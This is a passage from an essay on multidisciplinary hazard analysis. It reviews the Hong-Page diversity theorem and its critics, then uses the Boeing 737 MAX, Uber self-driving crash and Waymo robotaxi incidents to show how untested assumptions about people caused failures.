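Hong and Page (2004) make a better-known argument for mixed teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and has to choose between 20 of the highest scorers and 20 picked at random. They prove that a random group does better under certain conditions. They discuss improving a solution, such as an engine design, rather than finding hazards. They use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent and try to solve a problem, and warn that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict and trouble communicating.

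Their theorem needs the following premises, some of which they state and others of which are built into the set-up:

- Everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and a single solution is best.
- A problem solver never makes a solution worse, and stops when unable to improve it.
- The problem is difficult, so no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- The pool of solvers is diverse. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can find an improvement.
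- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck. This happens, for example, if members take turns and each starts where the last one stopped.
- Whoever picks the group draws each member independently from the pool, and can draw the same solver any number of times.

The theorem is that, with probability one, there are an N₁ and a larger N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the best N₁ out of another N drawn at random. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so by the diversity premise it always reaches the best solution. But if N is large enough, the best N₁ solvers will all be copies of the top scorer, so they get stuck wherever it does, and by the difficulty premise it gets stuck somewhere.

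A small example in Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this works. There are four possible solutions, and the table gives the one at which each solver stops:

| Starting solution and its value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

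A new member helps a group only if it can continue from where the others stop. Solver 1 has the best average, 0.75, but any number of copies of it starting from a will stop at b. Adding solver 2 lets the group continue from b to c and then to d. Solver 3 has the same average as solver 2 (about 0.69) and also differs from solver 1, but adding it to solver 1 doesn't help because it gets stuck at b too.

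### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued, among other criticisms, that the theorem is false as stated. The diversity premise requires only that some solver moves away from each inferior solution. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving. Adding a premise that no two solutions have the same value repairs the proof.

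Thompson also argued that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it assumes that the whole pool together always succeeds and that the best solver alone does not. The theorem also makes an odd comparison between a random group and a group of the best solvers. Thompson illustrates it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls give a random group that almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand rolls give plenty of copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that solver. No employer chooses between such groups, and people who work together can divide the work, as ten people painting a house would.

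Hong and Page partly anticipated the point about copies. They say the experts are identical only because the published version is simplified, and that in a more general version the best solvers become similar but not necessarily identical.

The dispute also covers Hong and Page's computer experiment. Solvers search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, each trying three step lengths of up to 20 places in order. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers scored 96.08 on average, and groups of the ten individually best solvers scored 93.52. Thompson reproduced this result but found that groups chosen for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the random groups did better because of randomness, which can improve algorithms.

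Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but thought the discussion of randomness valuable. Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that the result does come from diversity and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Hong and Page's measure treats a solver with step lengths 1, 2, 3 as completely different from one with 3, 1, 2, though both try the same three steps. The result seems to depend on how many different steps a group can try between them. Singer seems to be right about this, since in the sample groups that Thompson lists, the ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random ones use 19.

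That does not make Hong and Page's theorem evidence about real teams. Romaniega keeps a similar framework but removes the copies, changes other premises, and proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The main difficulty for a safety team is the diversity premise, which assumes that somebody in the pool can always see what is wrong. A team would need to establish that rather than assume it.

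Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), avoid copies. In their model, only certain skills can solve a problem, and each member has some chance of succeeding with each skill. Suppose there are 20 skills and two pairs. The members of the stronger pair each have a 50% chance with the same two skills. The members of the weaker pair each have only a 40% chance, but with two skills the other member lacks. On a hard problem, which just one of the 20 skills can solve, the weaker pair succeeds more often on average (8% against 7.5%) because its skills are more varied. On an easy problem, which any skill can solve, the stronger pair's greater ability gives it the higher success rate (94% against 87%).

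Geller and Misiurewicz also adapt the model to security, where defenders have to stop every line of attack and variety matters more. Suppose an attacker uses two lines out of 20, and each of two defenders has a 70% chance of stopping any line they cover. If both cover the same ten lines, they stop the whole attack about 20% of the time. If each covers a different ten, they stop it 49% of the time. Hazard analysis is closer to this version, since a hazard that the team misses stays in the system whatever else they find.

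### What the models leave out

All these models assume that people can cooperate with little or no difficulty. In the worked example, suppose the engineer and the specialist spend so much time explaining things to each other that each finds a quarter fewer hazards of both kinds. Their rates fall from 80% and 20% to 60% and 15%, and together they find 66%, the same as two engineers who lose no time. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) adds communication errors to Hong and Page's model. Diverse teams still tended to do better, but the size of their advantage depended on the problem and on how the team worked together. Working arrangements that reduced the harm from misunderstanding in some settings increased it in others. *The Logic of Diversity* (Shalizi, 2005) notes that Hong and Page show how well a group could do if properly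 organised, but not how to organise it.

The models also don't account for members who use the same word differently. An engineer counts a nurse as having "responded" to an alert when the phone records a tap, but the nurse takes responding to mean going to the bedside. They could agree that nurses respond within ten minutes while making different assumptions. Hong and Page's premise that everyone agrees on what counts as better can also fail, for instance if the engineer wants an alarm that misses fewer patients and the nurse wants one that interrupts less.

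Authority affects which hazards stay on the list when only one team member found them. Suppose the engineer leads the project and keeps everything the engineer found, which is 50% of the hazards. The specialist alone found another 34%. If the engineer rejects all of those, the list is the same as the one the engineer would have written alone, even though the document will name two disciplines. To list more hazards than two engineers who keep all of each other's findings, the team has to keep about half of what only the specialist found.

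A team could solve this by keeping every finding, but some findings are wrong. The worked example has no false alarms and counts all hazards equally. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method can be good at finding small faults but poor at finding the ones that cause most failures.

The hardest omission to correct is a hazard that no team member can see. Suppose a third of the hazards concern the operating organisation, such as a night shift with no doctor free, and neither the engineer nor the specialist ever finds one. The mixed pair then finds 56% of the hazards instead of 84%, but its list looks just as complete. Hong and Page's diversity premise rules this out, but their experiment does not satisfy it. Thompson points out that all 6,840 possible solvers get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest lies within 20 places ahead of it, so any team that reaches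 that point will stay there.

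## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Uber test car

Accident investigations provide some of the most detailed evidence on whether real design teams overlook hazards in the way these models predict, because investigators can compare what designers assumed with recordings of what people did. Two especially well-documented American designs are the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in which 346 people died in two crashes, and a self-driving test car that Uber was developing, which killed a pedestrian.

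Only the Uber car used AI. The software at the centre of the MAX crashes followed a fixed rule that engineers wrote by hand. The case is still relevant because the assumptions that failed were about pilots. A machine learning system that moved the same part of the aeroplane would have needed the same assumptions, and its designers could have tested them just as badly.

### What MCAS did

The MAX is a version of the Boeing 737 with larger engines. During early design work, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose upwards when the aeroplane flew at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

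The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives the original logic of MCAS:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels used for take-off and landing) fully retracted.
2. If either angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, so as to push the nose down.
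3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

MCAS pushes the nose down until the sensor's reading falls. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, MCAS keeps pushing until the pilots extend the flaps or use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

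Flight recorders captured this on three flights. On one Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain used the cutout switches, set them back to normal, and used them again when the problem returned almost at once. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed. On the same aeroplane's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew faced the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but only partly countered the last few, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

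In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the MAX flight manual, instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX developed an error of 59 degrees just after take-off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still forcing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The recorded data suggest that they later returned the switches to their normal position. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

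### Four assumptions and a hazard rating

Airliner manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on how bad its effects could be. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Under the FAA's current rule, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, meaning about once in a billion flight hours, and must not result from any single fault. A major failure, which might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload, only has to be "remote".

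Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It told the NTSB that its assessment had relied on assumptions about pilots, including these four:

1. Pilots readily recognise a movement that they did not command, and can counteract it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by adjusting the stabiliser.
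4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, these assumptions are part of W, the facts about the world. The requirement R is that the aeroplane stays under control after a false activation. The specification S covers how far and how fast MCAS can move the stabiliser, and the switches for stopping it. If W is true, a false activation gives the crew a few moments of extra work and then ends, so "major" is a reasonable rating, but otherwise the movement can continue until the aeroplane hits the ground. The rating therefore depended on how pilots behave. So did the decision to let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS, which would have been much harder to defend if the rating had been "catastrophic".

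Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models. They were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and the one about heavy control forces came almost word for word from the FAA's guide to flight testing. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots tried the changed version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

### A test that left out the cause

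Boeing tested how pilots would respond by making the stabiliser in an engineering simulator move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of the cause. It therefore did not simulate the faults that could activate MCAS, such as a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor.

Besides affecting MCAS, a false reading on a real MAX sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's displayed airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's.

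| What the pilots could notice | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, control column getting heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | No | Yes |
| Master Caution alert | No | Ethiopian Airlines flight |

Pilots in the simulator had a single problem with a fairly obvious remedy, whereas the crews on the accident flights had a stall warning, conflicting instruments and heavy controls at the same time, and had to work out which procedure to start with. The Lion Air crew who landed safely went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

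Boeing had written down its four assumptions about pilots, official guidance allowed them, and a Boeing test seemed to support them. Boeing also made a hidden assumption that the failure would occur without other alerts, so its cause would not affect how pilots reacted. Boeing chose to leave the cause out of the test, but its stabiliser safety assessment did not mention the extra alerts, so a reader of that document had no reason to ask about them.

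A team that keeps a list of assumptions can easily repeat this mistake. The entry "pilots correct the stabiliser at once: tested in simulator" looks complete, but it omits the test condition "with no other alerts". A pilot or a sensor engineer who saw that condition might well object.

The knowledge needed to raise that objection had existed for years. The NTSB cites a 1996 report in which the FAA's own human factors team warned that, in some aeroplanes, the secondary alerts from a major failure can make it hard for crews to identify the failure itself. French investigators described a similar problem after an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In that accident, a series of failure messages did not help the crew see that the airspeed probes had become blocked.

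### Missing expertise and scattered information

After the second crash, the FAA asked an international panel to review how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. A former NTSB chairman led the panel, which had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine civil aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), states that the FAA had "very few" human factors experts on its certification staff but does not give a number.

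The panel also found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. They were so extensive and fragmented that the panel had difficulty judging whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. Boeing did not update some of them as MCAS changed, and the design assumptions were not adequately reviewed or validated. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

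Even the pilots involved in approving the aeroplane had different expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that test pilots who work on certification may not know enough about airline operations, while pilots who evaluate operations may not know enough about certification.

Missing expertise and scattered information need different remedies. Hiring more human factors specialists adds expertise, but a specialist on the training board could not have questioned a function that the board barely knew about. The panel recommended more human factors staff and FAA involvement early enough for the agency to learn of all the design assumptions. It also wanted manufacturers to have a safety group that was independent of the designers and had the authority to influence the design.

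The FAA had asked the panel to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but the panel itself had no member with the necessary expertise, so it declined to judge. It told readers this so they would not mistake its findings for a complete list.

### What changed after the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. In two of them, one covering the MAX and the other covering all other US-certified airliners, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers reassess any assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, taking into account every alert that might accompany it. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for validating such assumptions with the help of human factors experts, and build those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit tools that show pilots which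 action is most urgent when several alerts arrive together.

Five years later, the FAA changed its main rule on assessing aircraft systems, but largely for other reasons. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, deals mainly with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, and with bringing American requirements closer to European ones. A working group completed the proposals behind it in May 2010. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them from the seven issued in 2019. The FAA can also respond to recommendations in other ways, so some of the seven may no longer be open.

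One of the four recommendations, from 2014, is that the FAA give its engineers guidance and training so that manufacturers' safety assessments of new technology fully identify and justify their assumptions. The new rule also requires aircraft systems to give crews the information they need about unsafe conditions in time to act on it.

The FAA advisory circular that came with the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, is more relevant to what went wrong with MCAS. Under the circular, when a safety assessment depends on the crew taking some action, the manufacturer should verify that the system provides the indication the crew relies on, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The manufacturer should consult engineers, pilots, flight attendants, maintenance staff and human factors specialists "as appropriate".

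This is close to a recommendation for a multidisciplinary team, but it leaves the manufacturer a lot of discretion. The FAA says complex situations "may need" a simulator or flight test. If the indications seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can treat the crew's action as successful. Boeing could have argued in good faith that a moving stabiliser met both conditions, as long as nobody mentioned the other alerts.

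A law Congress passed in 2020 sets a stricter condition. It bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must take account of the scientific consensus in human factors. The ban takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations that the law also requires.

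Manufacturers have also been writing their own guidance, all of it voluntary. A working group of human factors experts at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed twelve publications that followed the MAX crashes. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) observes that manufacturers had no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in their hazard assessments. Its first recommendation is a method for validating, documenting and tracking these assumptions.

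A year later, the same group published a method for predicting crew errors. In GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), the analysis goes as follows:

1. The team states its assumptions about the aircraft, the crew and the operating conditions.
2. It breaks the crew's work into tasks and asks what errors the crew could make in each.
3. It rates how severe each error would be if nothing in the design helped the crew to catch it.
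4. It identifies features that would help, such as an alert or a guard over a switch, and rates the error again.

The team needs knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety, and GAMA strongly recommends a different person for each. The human factors specialist should be the main author, which gives that person more influence than reviewing the finished document would.

The MAX accidents are a reason to examine two of the method's starting assumptions, which a team can challenge because they are written down. The group recommends assessing one crew error at a time. This keeps the work manageable, and the method does cover an error made while responding to a failure, but assessing errors separately can miss those that are harmless alone and dangerous together. The method also has the team assume that no equipment failure remains from before the crew boarded, unless the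 team has identified an exception. The sensor discrepancy on the Lion Air accident flight had already been present on the previous flight.

GAMA's most recent guidance, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), covers how to choose pilots for simulator tests. Regulators already expected manufacturers to test designs with representative pilots, but the guidance notes a lack of detailed criteria for choosing them. Development test pilots have usually attended a test pilot school and flown many types of aircraft. Airline pilots are generally more like the people who will use the product, but they are expensive and difficult to recruit, especially if the sample has to reflect different languages, body sizes and levels of experience.

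A team can include the right specialists and still not use them well. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, interviewed ten FAA staff about the boards that recommend pilot training for new aircraft. Six had chaired a board, and four were human factors specialists, a fairly recent addition to the boards. The specialists' roles were not clearly defined. None of the chairs had a solid understanding of what human factors could contribute, and more than one thought the specialists needed to know more about airline operations. Ten interviews are a small sample, but the result fits the earlier point that a mixed team loses its advantage if colleagues cannot recognise the value of one member's contribution.

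### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software struck and killed her. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

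| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the woman as the car approaches at about 45 mph |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

At 45 mph, a car travels about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 29 metres. The software therefore detected the woman at nearly four times the distance needed to stop, but it did not identify that she was crossing.

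The Uber test car's software predicted an object's path partly from its type, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified the woman the car struck as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The designers' assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks matched Arizona law, which did not allow her to cross where she did, but city drivers know that people cross outside crosswalks anyway.

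When the software detected the danger, the car was about 24 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act. By the same rough calculation, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, braking firmly at once would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

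Safety then depended on the assumption that the operator was watching the road, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. It described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. Such complacency is closely related to automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments.

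Uber had removed two safeguards that might have compensated. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, so nobody was there to notice that the operator was looking away. It had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing what they did. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available again during automated driving.

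As with the MAX, the most important assumption was known. Uber's design openly relied on the operator, and the NTSB refers to the risks from the software's limitations as "anticipated". But Uber lacked good evidence that one person could stay attentive for hours in a car that mostly drove itself. It could have collected some with the car's camera, which pointed at the operator.

The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving group lacked staff with backgrounds in safety management and had inadequate procedures for assessing risk. It treated these as signs of a poor safety culture, which it listed as a contributing factor in the crash. A safety engineer would normally ask what protection remains when somebody removes a backup, so one would plausibly have objected. But the NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and the other contributing factors it listed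 included the pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight of testing.

### What accident reports can establish

Accident reports are strong evidence of how a particular failure happened. Recorders show when MCAS moved the stabiliser and when the Uber operator looked up, so investigators do not have to rely on memories or on the company's account. We can be confident that assumptions about people were false in both cases and contributed to the crashes. The reports give weaker support to the claim that hidden assumptions are a main cause of failures, because the designers knew they were assuming that pilots would respond correctly and that the operator would watch the road.

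Investigators also study only designs that failed. Boeing used the same four assumptions about pilots on its other models, at a time when airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. An assumption can evidently be false for some crews and still cause very few accidents. To estimate how dangerous untested assumptions are, researchers would need to know how common they are in designs that never crash, which accident reports don't cover. Records of robotaxis in service are somewhat more useful for this, because researchers can compare incidents with miles driven.

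Hindsight also makes leaving the sensor's alerts out of the simulator look like an obvious mistake, because we now know that a faulty sensor caused two crashes. Boeing's engineers had to choose among very many possible failures and combinations of alerts, and the reports do not show how many similar omissions turned out to be harmless. The NTSB was careful about some of the limits of its MAX findings, which it based on preliminary information. Its officials said when they published the recommendations that they had not analysed the accident pilots' actions.

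Neither investigation can show that a mixed team would have prevented the deaths. Nobody can repeat the design of MCAS with a human factors specialist present and compare the results. Boeing's assessment already involved both engineers and pilots, and they still missed the problem. Other explanations also fit the facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were approving parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. A specialist under that pressure might have pointed out the missing alerts and still been overruled.

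## Systems in service: robotaxis and clinical AI

Unlike accident reports, records from systems in daily use can show how often an assumption causes no trouble, if someone counts the days without problems as well as the days with them. Driverless taxis and clinical AI both have long service records. Several hospitals and clinics have published their figures, but the taxi companies keep many of theirs private.

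Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In its two best-known recent problems, in San Francisco and Austin, cars stopped to request help from a person working remotely.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go and waits at the junction until somebody answers.

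Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some lights had failed by noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

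Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops by cars stuck in ordinary traffic.

At least three of the stopped cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. An official told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

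Outside experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* at first suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service and cut the cars off from remote staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed this among several possibilities, along with a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive. Waymo's explanation, published three days after the blackout, was a backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

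The design depended on the assumption that remote staff answer promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to its current scale. The assumption had therefore been true for years and stopped being true as the fleet grew. Waymo has not said publicly whether anyone had written it down with a limit on the number of cars.

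Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Both can be right, since power cuts are common but a large one had not previously affected a fleet of this size.

### How a backlog forms

A service can go from comfortable to gridlocked without any part of it breaking, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 300 cars on the road and ten remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every 30 minutes, so ten arrive each minute and the staff are busy half the time.

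Then the traffic lights fail, and each car asks after every three minutes of driving. At first, 100 requests arrive each minute, the staff answer 20, and the other 80 join the queue. A waiting car does not ask again, so the flow of requests slows as more of the fleet stops:

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars driving | Cars waiting | New requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 100 |
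| 3 | 148 | 152 | 49 |
| 10 | 69 | 231 | 23 |
| Eventually | 60 | 240 | 20 |

The queue grows until only 60 cars are driving. At that point requests have fallen to 20 a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. From then on, a typical car drives for three minutes and then waits twelve minutes for an answer.

This happens with little warning. With 300 cars, the staff can keep up until each car asks more often than once every 15 minutes, and then a queue builds. There is a similar threshold for fleet size. If every car asks after three minutes of driving, ten staff can serve 60 cars. A company that rehearsed a blackout with 50 cars would have found no problem, and might have recorded the assumption as tested.

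Hiring more people is an expensive solution. With 20 staff instead of ten, 180 cars would still be waiting about four and a half minutes each, and answering 100 requests a minute would take 50 staff. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If the cars asked for help a fifth as often, the original ten staff could just about keep up.

Waymo did something similar. It told the commission that it can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for less confirmation. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which warns the company that its assumption about prompt answers is failing. Both measures are specific to traffic lights, but an earthquake could make hundreds of cars ask for help at once for other reasons, such as rubble or crowds in the road.

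The underlying mistake resembles assuming that backups fail independently. A small staff can serve a large fleet if cars request help at unrelated times, because the busy and quiet moments average out. But a citywide event makes the cars request help at the same time. In this case, the event also led the city's dispatchers to call Waymo's hotline, and they too had to wait.

It is hard to tell how close the real service is to its limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. That ratio is of little use without knowing how often cars need help and how long each response takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. In January, Waymo would not tell a commission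 conference how many stops there were on 20 December. It released the number three weeks later.

City officials could probably have helped test the assumption beforehand, because they know how a large outage unfolds, including who will call whom. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans, developed with local officials, that allow for overwhelmed remote staff. Smith describes these officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite the city.

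### School buses in Austin

When a school bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to both an existing feature that keeps a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo released the new method on 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

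The older feature had worked acceptably because the predictions it received had not led to this conclusion. In assume-guarantee terms, the feature met its guarantee only under an assumption about another component, and an update to that component made the assumption false. Tests of the feature from before August therefore did not cover how it behaved with the updated component.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the National Highway Traffic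 Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo declined to suspend its service around schools and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the correction, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events, mostly from video:

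1. The Waymo, travelling in the opposite direction from the bus, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, and a car that had been behind it followed.

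Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. Until it sent a request for help, the Waymo had behaved better than most of the human drivers nearby.

The November correction concerned cars that move because their software determines that they are in the way. In January, the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Both cases involved the same hazard, a car passing a school bus while children might be crossing, but different assumptions failed. A company that treats these violations as one fault with one cause could fully correct that cause and still see violations continue.

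Waymo told Senator Markey that its driving system can reject a suggestion from remote staff, a safeguard that might have helped in the Austin case. Markey argues in his report that the case casts doubt on this assurance. At a minimum, the safeguard did not work that morning. He also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas and need only a local licence. This agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

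The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A human factors specialist would want to know what the agent could see, for how long, and whether the image showed the stop arms. The wording of the question also matters because it combines two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" to either releases the car. As with the operator in Uber's test car, the design relied on a person to handle what the software could not, though this person was hundreds of miles away and had not been watching the road beforehand.

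In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also look at what caused these later incidents. Opening a query is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

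### Missing denominators

"Most incidents came after the fix" is hard to interpret without that total and the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the period afterwards is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because NHTSA put Waymo's weekly mileage at about two million in October 2025, and it had roughly doubled by February 2026.

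Even a much lower rate would mean the correction was incomplete. If NHTSA's count includes the 12 cases for which Waymo received citations before 17 November, at least 13 others must have followed.

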